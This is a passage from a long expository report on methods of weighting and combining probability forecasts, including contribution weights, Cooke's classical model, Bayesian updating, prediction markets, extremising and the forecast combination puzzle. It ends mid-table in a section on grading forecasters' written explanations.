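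1. Average everyone's forecasts on each settled question and score the average.
2. Remove one person and score the average again.
3. Subtract the crowd's Brier score with that person from its score without them, and average the differences over the questions the person answered. This is the person's contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution is not positive, and weight the rest in proportion to their contributions.

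In the next example, three people forecast two events, and both events happen. Brier scores are on the 0 to 1 scale.

| Forecaster | First event | Second event | Average Brier score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.145 | −0.0025 |
| Pavel | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.145 | −0.0025 |
| Rosa | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.145 | +0.0200 |
| Simple average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.125 | |

All three are equally accurate, but only Rosa was confident about the second event, so removing Rosa hurts the crowd's forecast most. Olga and Pavel duplicate each other, and the crowd would do slightly better without one of them.

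The example also shows a weakness in the method. Rosa gets all the weight because nobody else has a positive contribution, yet Rosa's own score is worse than the simple average's. Each contribution measures the effect of removing one person from the full crowd, but the method may remove half the crowd at once. This mismatch should matter less when there are hundreds of forecasters and many of them are kept.

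Budescu and Chen tested the method on a website where volunteers gave probabilities for current events. Between July 2010 and January 2012, 1,233 people forecast 104 events, and 420 of them answered at least ten. Budescu and Chen predicted each event with weights from the other 103. They used a score that runs up to 100, which converts to these Brier scores on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Combined forecast | People included | Average Brier score |
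|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 0.117 |
| Positive contributors, equally weighted | 220 | 0.135 |
| Simple average of people with ten or more answers | 420 | 0.163 |
| Simple average of everyone | 1,233 | 0.164 |
| Weights from individual scores, best 220 people | 220 | 0.199 |
| Weights from individual scores | 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights produced a forecast with 28% less error than the simple average. About 60% of this gain came from dropping people and the rest from giving the remaining people unequal weights.

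Weighting forecasters by their individual scores did worse than not weighting them. Budescu and Chen attribute this to forecasters' answers being highly correlated, so that nearly everyone scores well on some events and badly on others, which makes the scores a poor guide to who knows more. The volunteers also chose which events to forecast, so relative scores might have done better than these raw ones. The drop is still surprisingly large, because weights proportional to scores of 75 and 90 out of 100 would be fairly close to equal. Much may depend on exactly how Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights.

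A stricter test used 90 new events and based the weights only on events that had already settled. Contribution weights beat the simple average on 71 of the new events and lowered the average Brier score from 0.164 to 0.121. Budescu and Chen describe this as a 39% improvement, but the drop between these two averages is about 26%. The method did worse than the simple average on the 16 economic events, raising the score from 0.163 to 0.214.

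Budescu and Chen also applied contribution weights to professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth from a European Central Bank survey. Each forecaster divided 100% among ranges of possible values, which the researchers merged into seven. A perfect forecast scored 100, and spreading the probability evenly would have scored 57.2. For inflation, the simple average scored 57.9 and contribution weights scored 61.0. For growth, contribution weights raised the score from 53.4 to 54.5, which was still worse than an even spread.

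Among 76 regular inflation forecasters, 15 individually scored below an even spread but still improved the crowd's forecast on average. Some helped only in certain years. Selecting forecasters by individual accuracy would probably have excluded them.

Budescu and Chen then kept only the top few contributors. Accuracy peaked at 62.6 with the best six people, equally weighted. With fewer than three, the result was worse than the simple average of everyone. Six fits the advice of Mannes and colleagues to average three to six well-chosen experts, but Budescu and Chen found it by comparing group sizes after the outcomes were known. Nobody could have known in 1999 that six would be best. When they kept fewer than 16 people, equal weights beat unequal ones, perhaps because unequal weights added more noise than information.

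### Cooke's classical model

The methods above need many forecasts from each person. A ministry that wants to know how fast an ice sheet will melt may have only ten specialists and no time to build their records. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", the specialists take a short test instead. Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

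Cooke (2013) explains in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that experts first answer questions, often about ten, from their own field whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert usually gives a low, middle and high value, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the true answer is lower. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle, 45% between the middle and high, and 5% above the high.

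The analysts then calculate a p-value, which is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these percentages by at least as much as the real expert did. Informativeness measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. The next table shows three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

| | Sofia | Tomas | Uma |
|---|---|---|---|
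| True answers below the low value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Between the low and middle values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Between the middle and high values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Above the high value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| p-value | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Informativeness | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Product | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.012 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 |

Tomas is slightly overconfident but gives narrower ranges than Sofia, so his weight is nearly the same as hers. Uma's ranges are the narrowest, but they miss eight of the 20 answers, and her p-value falls below the cut-off. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

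The p-value falls very quickly as an expert becomes overconfident, and many experts are. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that only 133 of 516 experts in recent studies had a p-value above 0.05, though most studies had one or two such experts.

Cooke objects to averaging Brier scores over questions because the average can favour badly calibrated experts. In his example, two weather forecasters each use ten probabilities of rain, from 5% to 95%, and give each probability on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. The second is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17.

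For a collective forecast, however, the Brier score seems to favour the right person, because anyone who has noticed the second forecaster's habit can predict rain perfectly. Cooke's emphasis on calibration makes more sense when a decision-maker has to take an expert's stated ranges at face value, as in a safety assessment.

### The dispute over Cooke's weights

An outcome such as the sea level in 2100 will not be known in time to test the weights. Researchers therefore hold back some of the test questions, calculate weights from the rest and check how well the combined forecast does on the ones they held back.

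Clemen held back one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, a margin that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng, using a similar procedure, found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights in 28 studies but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40.

Cooke argues that holding back one question at a time is biased against his method, and illustrates this with a simpler rule that weights experts by the probability they gave to everything that happened. Suppose two experts forecast coin tosses, and one always gives heads an 80% chance while the other always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have done equally well, so the combined forecast is 50%. If a researcher holds back one tail, the remaining tosses have one more head than tails. The first expert's weight becomes four times the second's, and the combined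 forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance, because the chance of heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the researcher holds back a head instead, the combined forecast gives that head only a 32% chance.

The bias is real, because removing a question always improves the records of people who got it wrong. The size of the effect also shows a problem with the weights, which should not change fourfold after one coin toss.

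Later tests held back more questions at once. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 45. Cooke and colleagues used four-fifths of the questions to set the weights in 49 newer studies, and these weights beat equal weights in 42. The forecasts combined with Cooke's weights were somewhat less well calibrated than those with equal weights (an average p-value of 0.43 compared with 0.54), but they were more informative.

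These comparisons use Cooke's own score, the product of p-value and informativeness, so they favour a method designed to maximise it. Cooke notes that Eggstaff and colleagues also found an advantage for the method when they measured how close the middle estimates were to the truth, which is better evidence for anyone who does not accept his score.

An expert's weight can depend heavily on which test questions are used. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

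They also tested whether differences between experts are due to luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a study, producing imaginary experts who differed only by chance, and repeated this 1,000 times per study. If the real differences were also due to chance, the real panel's average p-value should exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did in 20.

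Cooke and colleagues think this undermines equal weighting, which in their view assumes that experts do not differ. But someone could believe that experts differ and still prefer equal weights, because ten questions may be too few to show who is better. Huang, Broomell and Golman make the general point in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that a weighting scheme is only as reliable as the estimates it uses.

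### Updating by likelihood

Another method updates the weights after every question. Everyone usually starts with the same weight. When a question settles, the organisers multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. For example, if someone gave an event a 30% chance and it did not happen, the organisers multiply that person's weight by 0.7.

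In this example, three forecasters consider three events, all of which happen.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| First forecast | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Weight afterwards | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Second forecast | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weight afterwards | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Third forecast | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight afterwards | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The final weights also follow directly from the products of each person's forecasts, which are 0.504, 0.18 and 0.06. Dividing each by their sum, 0.744, gives 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08. If A, B and C now give a fourth event probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the weighted forecast is

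0.68 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.61,

compared with a simple average of 0.47.

This method applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, to the question of which forecaster to follow. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) traces the rule's use for combining forecasts to work by DeSantis and colleagues in 1988.

Log loss is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better. With *N* forecasters and equal starting weights, the collective forecast's total log loss can never exceed the best forecaster's by more than ln *N*.

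1. Let *P*ᵢ be the product of the probabilities that person *i* gave to what happened. That person's total log loss is −ln *P*ᵢ.
2. Start everyone at 1/*N* and leave the weights unscaled. After any number of questions, they add up to (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ)/*N*.
3. On each question, the probability that the collective forecast gave to what happened equals this sum after the question divided by the sum before it.
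4. Multiply these ratios over all the questions. Everything cancels except the final sum, since the first sum is 1. The product of the collective forecast's probabilities is therefore (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₙ)/*N*, which is at least *P*ᵦₑₛₜ/*N*.
5. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives: collective loss ≤ best forecaster's loss + ln *N*.

In the example, the collective forecast gave the three events probabilities of 0.633, 0.532 and 0.737. Their product is 0.248, which is the average of the three forecasters' own products, 0.504, 0.18 and 0.06. The collective forecast's total log loss is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for A. The gap of 0.71 is within the limit of ln 3, or 1.10.

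With 1,000 forecasters, the limit is 6.9, about the loss from forecasting 50% on ten questions. The limit does not grow with the number of questions, so over 200 questions the collective forecast's average loss per question is at most 0.035 higher than the best forecaster's. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, and nobody has to know in advance who the best forecaster is.

The guarantee is weaker against the simple average, which can beat every individual. The weights also tend to concentrate on one person. After only three questions, A has more than eight times C's weight, although three answers are very little evidence of skill. The rule treats each answer as strong evidence because it assumes that the same forecaster is the right one to follow on every question.

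The organisers could soften the rule by raising each multiplier to a power below 1, though the ln *N* limit would then no longer apply. With a power of 0.2, the weights in the example become 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The organisers should also cap forecasts, as with the log score, because otherwise giving 0% to something that then happens would permanently reduce a person's weight to zero. People who skip a question can keep the weight they had, which is equivalent to assuming they agreed with the collective forecast.

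### The link to weighted majority algorithms

Computer scientists developed similar rules for combining yes-or-no predictions. In Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the algorithm chooses the answer with more total weight behind it. It then multiplies the weight of each expert who was wrong by a fixed number below 1, such as one half. If there are *N* experts and the best one makes *m* mistakes, the version that halves weights makes at most about 2.4(*m* + log₂ *N*) mistakes.

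Likelihood updating works the same way, except that the multiplier depends on how wrong the person was. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, which equals *e*^(−loss) when loss is measured as log loss. Using probabilities instead of votes also gives a much stronger guarantee, because likelihood updating adds at most a fixed amount to the best forecaster's loss, while the weighted majority algorithm may make more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert.

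Organisers can use the Brier score in the same formula. Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, multiply each weight by *e*^(−Brier score), with scores on the 0 to 2 scale. They prove that the combined forecast's total Brier score exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln *N*, and that no method can guarantee a smaller gap. To get this guarantee, they have to replace the weighted average with a more complicated formula.

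They tested the method on eight bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and four bookmakers' odds for 10,087 tennis matches. Its total error stayed close to that of whichever bookmaker had done best so far, even though some bookmakers did badly and the leader in football kept changing. When they used a weighted average instead, the largest gap in the tennis data roughly doubled, exceeding ln 4, or 1.39. That is still tiny over more than 10,000 matches, so most surveys could use the simpler average.

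### Betting on scientific questions

In a prediction market, people gain influence by winning money. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990) proposed such markets for scientific disputes. Hanson complained that academic institutions reward researchers for telling a good story and being popular with colleagues, and too little for turning out to be right. When the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915, other scientists called it impossible. He died in 1930, decades before they accepted it.

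In a betting market, Wegener could have offered to bet on his theory at odds that implied a 20% chance of vindication. Critics who thought the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let the 20% stand as the public estimate. Anyone who privately found it plausible could have bet on it for profit, and Wegener or his children could have sold his bets at a higher price as evidence accumulated. Bettors who side with a correct minority win more than those who side with a correct majority.

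Hanson also thought markets could pay for research. A foundation that wanted to know the mass of a subatomic particle could subsidise bets on it without choosing a laboratory to fund. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, bets on the result before publishing it, and makes $400,000 when the price moves.

The blog Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objects that few bettors will have run an experiment, so most can add only opinions. This is a serious objection to using markets to settle scientific questions, unless subsidies are large enough to fund experiments. The objection is weaker when markets are used to measure what people already know, because such a measure should collect informed opinions. Researchers inspired by Hanson's paper have tried using markets this way. Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science*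 (2015) describes how Dreber and colleagues added markets to a project that repeated published psychology studies. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018) reports that another market did very well at predicting which of 21 social science studies would replicate.

Hanson considered more than thirty problems. One is that uninformed bettors might dominate, but he expected most of them to lose their stake and leave. Markets with few traders could use an automated dealer that always offers to buy and sell. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets with such a dealer were more accurate than those in which people traded only with each other, especially on questions with little activity. Questions that take decades to settle are a harder problem. Traders can sell before the end, but Hanson admits that they have less reason to correct a wrong price when the reward is so far away.

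### Wealth as a weight

Hanson answered the worry about rich bettors by saying that they lose their money if they bet carelessly. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show how this could work. They assume that every trader follows the Kelly rule, which sizes each bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. If a trader believes that an event has probability *p*, and the market price *m* is lower than *p*, the trader bets a fraction (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on it.

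The market price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m*, the trader's probability divided by the market price. Likelihood updating multiplies a forecaster's weight by the same factor. Suppose A, B and C from the earlier example start with €100 each. On the first question the price is 0.633, so A bets €45 and ends up with €126. After three questions they have €203, €73 and €24, or 68%, 24% and 8% of the money.

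This works because the traders started with equal wealth. If C starts with €1,000, C still has 47% of the money after three questions, despite having the worst record. The market price for the fourth event is then 0.44 instead of 0.61. A trader who starts with a share *w* of the money has a limit of ln(1/*w*) instead of ln *N*. For A, the limit here is ln 12, or 2.48, so the market may take longer to catch up with A.

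Real traders also differ in how much they will bet. If some bet only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, their weight is their wealth multiplied by that fraction. A cautious expert may therefore have less influence than a reckless trader until the reckless trader loses money. People can also top up their accounts from a salary or bet to insure themselves against a loss, neither of which reflects accuracy.

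Markets have an advantage over weights based on accuracy scores, because copying the crowd does not increase anyone's influence. Somebody who agrees with the price has no reason to bet and so gains no wealth. Winnings resemble Budescu and Chen's contribution scores in this respect.

A survey could avoid unequal fortunes by giving everybody the same amount of play money, although Hanson doubted that play money would give people strong enough incentives. Or it could ask people for probabilities instead. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found no significant difference in accuracy between markets and polls that combined people's stated probabilities, and the two were equally good at identifying elite forecasters.

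### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Organisers can also use the same weights to average people's log-odds instead of their probabilities, then convert the result back into a probability. The log-odds of an event with probability *p* are the natural logarithm of its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99% have log-odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities makes little difference when forecasts are moderate. In the example with A, B and C, the weighted average is 0.614 using log-odds and 0.611 using probabilities. The difference is much larger when a forecaster is nearly certain. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, consider one expert who gives an outcome a 0.1% chance and another who gives it 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 25%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 3%.

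If both experts are well calibrated, 3% is more sensible. The first must have strong evidence to say 0.1%, while 50% suggests that the second has no evidence either way. If the first expert is careless, 3% could be a terrible forecast. Suppose nine members of the public say 50% and a tenth says one in a million without much thought. Averaging their probabilities gives 45%, but averaging their log-odds gives 20%.

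The same problem makes it difficult to learn the right weights. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one gives a one-in-a-million chance to something that happens while the other gives it 50%. Averaging their log-odds gives the event about 0.1%, for a log loss of 6.9. If the first expert had said one in a billion, the loss would have been more than 10. A single forecast can cause an unlimited loss, so no learning rule can guarantee a recovery from it.

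Neyman and Roughgarden solve this by assuming the experts are calibrated, which makes extreme mistakes rare. Their algorithm starts with equal weights. After each question, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the log loss, with smaller shifts for a longer expected series of questions. They prove that its average loss per question approaches that of the best fixed set of weights chosen with hindsight. This is a harder standard than matching the best expert, because the best mixture often beats every individual expert. The result still holds if the experts are only roughly calibrated, as long as none understates a probability by more than a constant factor.

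Members of the public are unlikely to meet this condition, especially near 0% and 100%. A general survey should probably average probabilities, or limit answers to between 1% and 99% before averaging log-odds. Log-odds are a better choice for a small group whose calibration the organisers have checked.

### Extremising

A weighted average of probabilities is often too close to 50%, even when every forecaster is well calibrated. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) attribute this to how information is spread among forecasters.

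In their example, a basket contains a fair coin and a coin with two heads. Somebody draws one at random, and two people each see a flip that comes up heads. Each correctly concludes that the coin has a 2/3 chance of being two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the best combined forecast is 4/5. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3 in both cases, because neither person's forecast includes the other's evidence.

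Extremising corrects for this by moving the combined probability *p* away from 50%:

extremised forecast = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*).

This is the same as multiplying the log-odds by *a*. When *a* is 1, nothing changes, and larger values push the forecast further from 50%. For the two coin-watchers who saw different flips, *a* = 2 gives exactly the right answer:

(2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²) = (4/9)/(5/9) = 4/5.

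With the same *a*, the earlier weighted forecast of 0.61 would become 0.71.

The right value of *a* depends on how much information people share. It should be higher for strangers with different sources than for colleagues who read the same reports and discuss them. You can't tell how much they share from the forecasts alone, since both coin-watchers say 2/3 whether or not they saw the same flip. The usual solution is to try several values of *a* on settled questions and keep the one that scores best. Satopää and colleagues warn that this can fit chance patterns in the old data. They also cite work by Mellers and colleagues in which extremising improved forecasts of international events.

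Extremising away from 50% can move a forecast in the wrong direction when an event is rare. Suppose coups happen in 10% of countries like the one in question, and two analysts with separate evidence each raise the probability to 20%. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule gives 36%. The formula with *a* = 2 treats 20% as evidence against a coup and lowers the forecast to 6%. For questions with a known historical frequency, organisers should move the forecast away from that frequency, which they could do by subtracting the frequency's log-odds from the forecast's, multiplying the difference by *a* and adding the frequency's log-odds back.

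### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mostly on how many people take part, how long their records are and how much their information overlaps. A survey may therefore need to change methods as its records grow.

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| First round, or very short records | Equal weights | Uninformed answers dilute informed ones |
| Large survey with long records | Average the top scorers equally | Lucky people get in, and the group may share a bias |
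| Large, varied crowd whose members answer many of the same questions | Contribution weights | Noisy estimates exclude useful people |
| A few specialists and no time to build records | Cooke's classical model | One test question can transform the weights |
| Steady stream of questions and a few sources, one of which may be much better | Likelihood updating | One source soon gets nearly all the weight |
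| People who want to revise their forecasts continually | A market, with equal starting money if possible | Wealth and boldness count as well as accuracy |
| General public, with some careless extreme answers | Average probabilities | Well-founded confidence has too little effect |
| Small group with proven calibration | Average log-odds | One extreme mistake can ruin the forecast |
| Forecasters with separate sources of information | Extremise, with *a* above 1 | The forecast becomes overconfident if *a* is too high |
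| Forecasters who share most of their information | Little or no extremising | The forecast stays slightly too cautious |

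## How much weighting improves on a simple average

Weights based on track records take work to calculate, make a survey harder to explain and can make a forecast worse, so organisers need to know how much accuracy they could gain. In large forecasting projects, reweighting existing answers has lowered the Brier score by roughly 1% to 11%, and extremising probably accounts for part of that. Budescu and Chen's contribution weights lowered it by about 26% on new events. Groups of proven forecasters have beaten ordinary crowds by 20% or more, but they also had more experience and worked harder.

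### The forecast combination puzzle

In 2004 the economists Stock and Watson compared several ways of combining economic forecasts. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best methods were often those that adjusted the weights to past data only a little or not at all. Stock and Watson called this the "forecast combination puzzle". It is puzzling because the ideal weights can never do worse than equal weights, which are always one of the options. But the ideal weights have to be estimated, and the estimates can be far off.

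Suppose two forecasters estimate next year's inflation. Neither is biased and their errors are independent, but one has an error variance of 1 and the other of 2. If the better forecaster gets a weight of *w*, the combined forecast has an error variance of

*w*² + 2(1 − *w*)² = 2/3 + 3(*w* − 2/3)².

| Weight on the better forecaster | Error variance of the combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 |
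| 0.67 | 0.667 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ideal weights, 2/3 and 1/3, reduce the error variance by only 11% compared with equal weights. If the better forecaster's weight goes above 0.83, the combined forecast is worse than a simple average. So even organisers who correctly identify the better forecaster can lose accuracy by giving that forecaster too much weight.

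A short record makes such mistakes common. Suppose the organisers have ten past questions and weight each forecaster in inverse proportion to their average squared error. If errors follow a bell curve, there is an 8% chance that the better forecaster's weight will exceed 0.83 and a 14% chance that the worse forecaster will, by luck, get more than half the weight. On average, the estimated weights still do slightly better than equal ones, with an error variance of about 0.725.

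The closer two forecasters are in skill, the more past questions the organisers need before estimated weights do as well on average as equal weights. The next table shows roughly how many they need when the better forecaster's error variance is 1.

| Worse forecaster's error variance | Ideal weight on the better forecaster | Largest possible gain over equal weights | Past questions needed to break even |
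|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 11% | 7 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 4% | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 1% | 120 |

In the last row, the organisers would need 120 settled questions just to avoid losing accuracy, and even perfect weights would improve it by less than 1%. If the two forecasters are equally good, estimating the weights can only add noise, as *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) notes.

Error in estimating the weights is also the usual explanation of the forecast combination puzzle in economics. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Smith and Wallis showing that estimated weights are often further from the ideal than equal weights are. Large gains from weighting could make up for this error, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites Elliott's finding that the possible gains are often too small. Conditions also change,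 so a forecaster who did best in calm years may do badly in a recession.

More sophisticated methods also often fail to beat a simple average. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two standard statistical methods for forecasting time series. The network did very well against other forecasting models, but it beat an equally weighted average of the two methods in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

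### Shared errors make it harder

When forecasters make similar mistakes, the ideal weights also depend on how much their errors overlap, which the organisers have to estimate too. If the two forecasters' errors have a covariance of *c*, the ideal weight on the better one is

(2 − *c*)/(3 − 2*c*).

When the covariance *c* is 1, a correlation of about 0.7, the organisers should ignore the worse forecaster entirely. But if they estimate *c* at 0.5 from a short record, the formula gives the better forecaster a weight of only 0.75. If they estimate it at 1.25, the weights become 1.5 and −0.5, so the combined forecast moves away from the worse forecaster's. Those weights produce an error variance of 1.25, the same as equal weights, compared with 1 for the ideal weights.

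The problem grows with the number of forecasters. Suppose the organisers choose whichever weights would have minimised the combined forecast's squared error on *n* past questions. With *N* unbiased forecasters whose errors follow a bell curve, the expected squared error on new questions exceeds the ideal by a fraction

(*N* − 1)/(*n* − *N*).

Estimating the weights from 100 past questions raises the expected squared error by only 1% for two forecasters, compared with using ideal weights. For 35 forecasters, about as many as answer the Philadelphia survey of economists, it raises the error by 52%. Few crowds differ enough in skill for ideal weights to improve on a simple average by enough to make up for that. This approach can't work for a survey of thousands of people, because there would be more weights to estimate than questions. These problems are a good reason to prefer simpler rules,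 such as averaging the top scorers equally, even though such rules ignore most of the information about which forecasters make the same mistakes.

Estimated weights can beat equal weights even with very little data when the forecasts clearly differ in quality. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) combined two weather forecasts to predict the date of the season's first hard freeze. Only 19 past forecasts were available to learn from, but one source was clearly better than the other, and most methods that estimated weights did better than equal weighting.

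### What the superforecasters added

*Crowd Prediction Systems* provides some of the best evidence on human forecasters. It compares four groups from the Good Judgment Project in the last season of the IARPA tournament, using 136 questions on geopolitics, economics and public health. Two groups were superforecasters, who had all qualified in earlier seasons, and two larger groups were ordinary forecasters. In each pair, one group forecast in teams whose members could talk to each other but gave their own probabilities, and the other traded in a market with play money.

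The study combined the teams' forecasts in two ways, with a simple average of everybody's latest forecast and with an algorithm. The algorithm dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and extremised the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%). It also took account of how often people updated, how long they spent on the platform and how they scored on tests. Brier scores in the table are on the 0 to 2 scale.

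| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in teams | 430 | 139 | |
| Teams, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 | 27% |
| Teams, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 | 23% |
| People in the market | 404 | 122 | |
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 | 20% |

The choice of forecasters mattered more than the algorithm, which improved the ordinary teams' score by 11% and the superforecasters' by 6%. A simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 0.166, while the full algorithm applied to the larger crowd scored 0.203 (lower is better). The study reports this lead as 15%, but the scores imply about 18%.

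The algorithm gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median forecaster in the ordinary teams and 13 times in the superforecasters' teams. A forecaster with 16 times the median weight would probably have less than 4% of the total weight in a crowd of 430 people who all answer, but 80% in a group of five if the other four had equal weights.

The superforecasters outperformed the ordinary teams entirely because they were better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. They were no better calibrated. Organisers could not have closed the gap by adjusting the ordinary crowd's probabilities up or down, because the crowd lacked some of the superforecasters' information or judgement.

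A small number of superforecasters was enough to beat the full algorithm applied to the ordinary teams. The researchers tried ten different pairs of the ten superforecaster teams, each pair having 24 to 28 people, and every pair beat it. Using two teams instead of all ten worsened the average Brier score from 0.166 to 0.176.

These results do not show what weighting would achieve in an ordinary survey. The superforecasters had more experience and worked alongside other superforecasters, and the project invited them to workshops. On average, they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Teamwork can't explain the whole lead, since the superforecasters in the market traded alone and still did 20% better than ordinary traders. Most of them had also chosen or kept the format they were used to rather than being randomly assigned one, which makes the comparison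 between teams and markets less reliable.

The comparison also leaves the superforecasters out of the ordinary crowd, whereas a survey would start with everyone. Of that ordinary crowd, 62% had joined only that season. If both sets of teams had answered every question in the same proportions, a simple average of all 569 people would have scored 0.213 or better, because the combined forecast's Brier score can't be higher than the weighted average of the two groups' scores. The superforecasters' lead over everyone combined would then have been at most 22%, compared with their 27% lead over the others.

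### Small groups on Metaculus

On Metaculus, small groups with good records did much less well. Before each yes-or-no question opened, a staff member ranked users by a reputation score based on their participation and past results. The staff member then compared the median forecast of the 5 to 30 highest-ranked people on each question with the medians for everyone else and for the whole crowd. All the medians gave more weight to recent forecasts. The data included 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters.

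The top five did worse than everyone else combined, however many people had answered. Groups of 20 or more generally beat the others when fewer than 200 people had answered, but no small group clearly beat the full crowd. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the small groups did worse on average than the full crowd.

The reputation scores did contain useful information. The highest-ranked people did a lot better than random groups of the same size, and the crowd did worse without them. But removing the lowest-ranked people also made the crowd slightly worse. Newcomers to Metaculus started with a reputation slightly below average, so the lowest-ranked people may have included many newcomers as well as bad forecasters.

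The Metaculus Prediction, which weighted all forecasters by their past results and extremised the combined forecast, was usually the most accurate. Track records therefore seemed to help when Metaculus used them to adjust a large crowd's forecast, but not when it used them to choose a few people to replace the crowd.

Metaculus has since stopped relying on this method. According to its *FAQ*, Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, and its main forecast is now a median weighted only by how recent each answer is. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* also describes a time-weighted combination of everyone's forecasts.

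The weighted forecast was only slightly better than the median. On questions that settled in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the median (on the 0 to 1 scale). A comment on *exploring metaculus community predictions* gives scores of 0.122 and 0.127 across all questions. These gains of about 1% and 4% come from weighting and extremising together, and may not justify a complicated model that users cannot check for themselves.

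### Select crowds

Mannes, Soll and Larrick reached a more favourable conclusion about small groups in 2014. They used simulations and 90 existing data sets to test "select crowds", which average the judgments of the top few scorers with equal weight. Groups of five were accurate in a wide range of conditions, though only modestly more accurate than the full crowd. Soll says in Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* that the method is meant for choosing from perhaps 30 to 100 people.

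According to the lecture slides *EBDM session5*, the three researchers expected two things to matter. One is how much people differ in ability, because selection is pointless if everyone is equally good. The other is how often two people's estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, called bracketing, because averaging then cancels part of their errors.

The Philadelphia survey, which Mannes and colleagues also used, seems well suited to a select crowd because its economists shared most of their error. Leaving out most forecasters would reduce accuracy more in a survey where they err in different directions.

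### Track records and written explanations

A track record has to identify accurate forecasters better than the other information organisers might use to choose them. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, tested whether the reasons people give for their forecasts reveal who is accurate. They used 55,463 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, each with a written explanation of at least ten words. An AI model, GPT-4o, graded each explanation for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics, relying on gut feeling or showing extreme confidence. A formula fitted to earlier results then combined the grades into a single score.

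The researchers compared this score with past accuracy for 990 people who took part in successive seasons. The correlations in the table are averages over three pairs of seasons.

| Predictor | Correlation with a person's accuracy over a season | Correlation with the accuracy of a single forecast |
|---|---|---|
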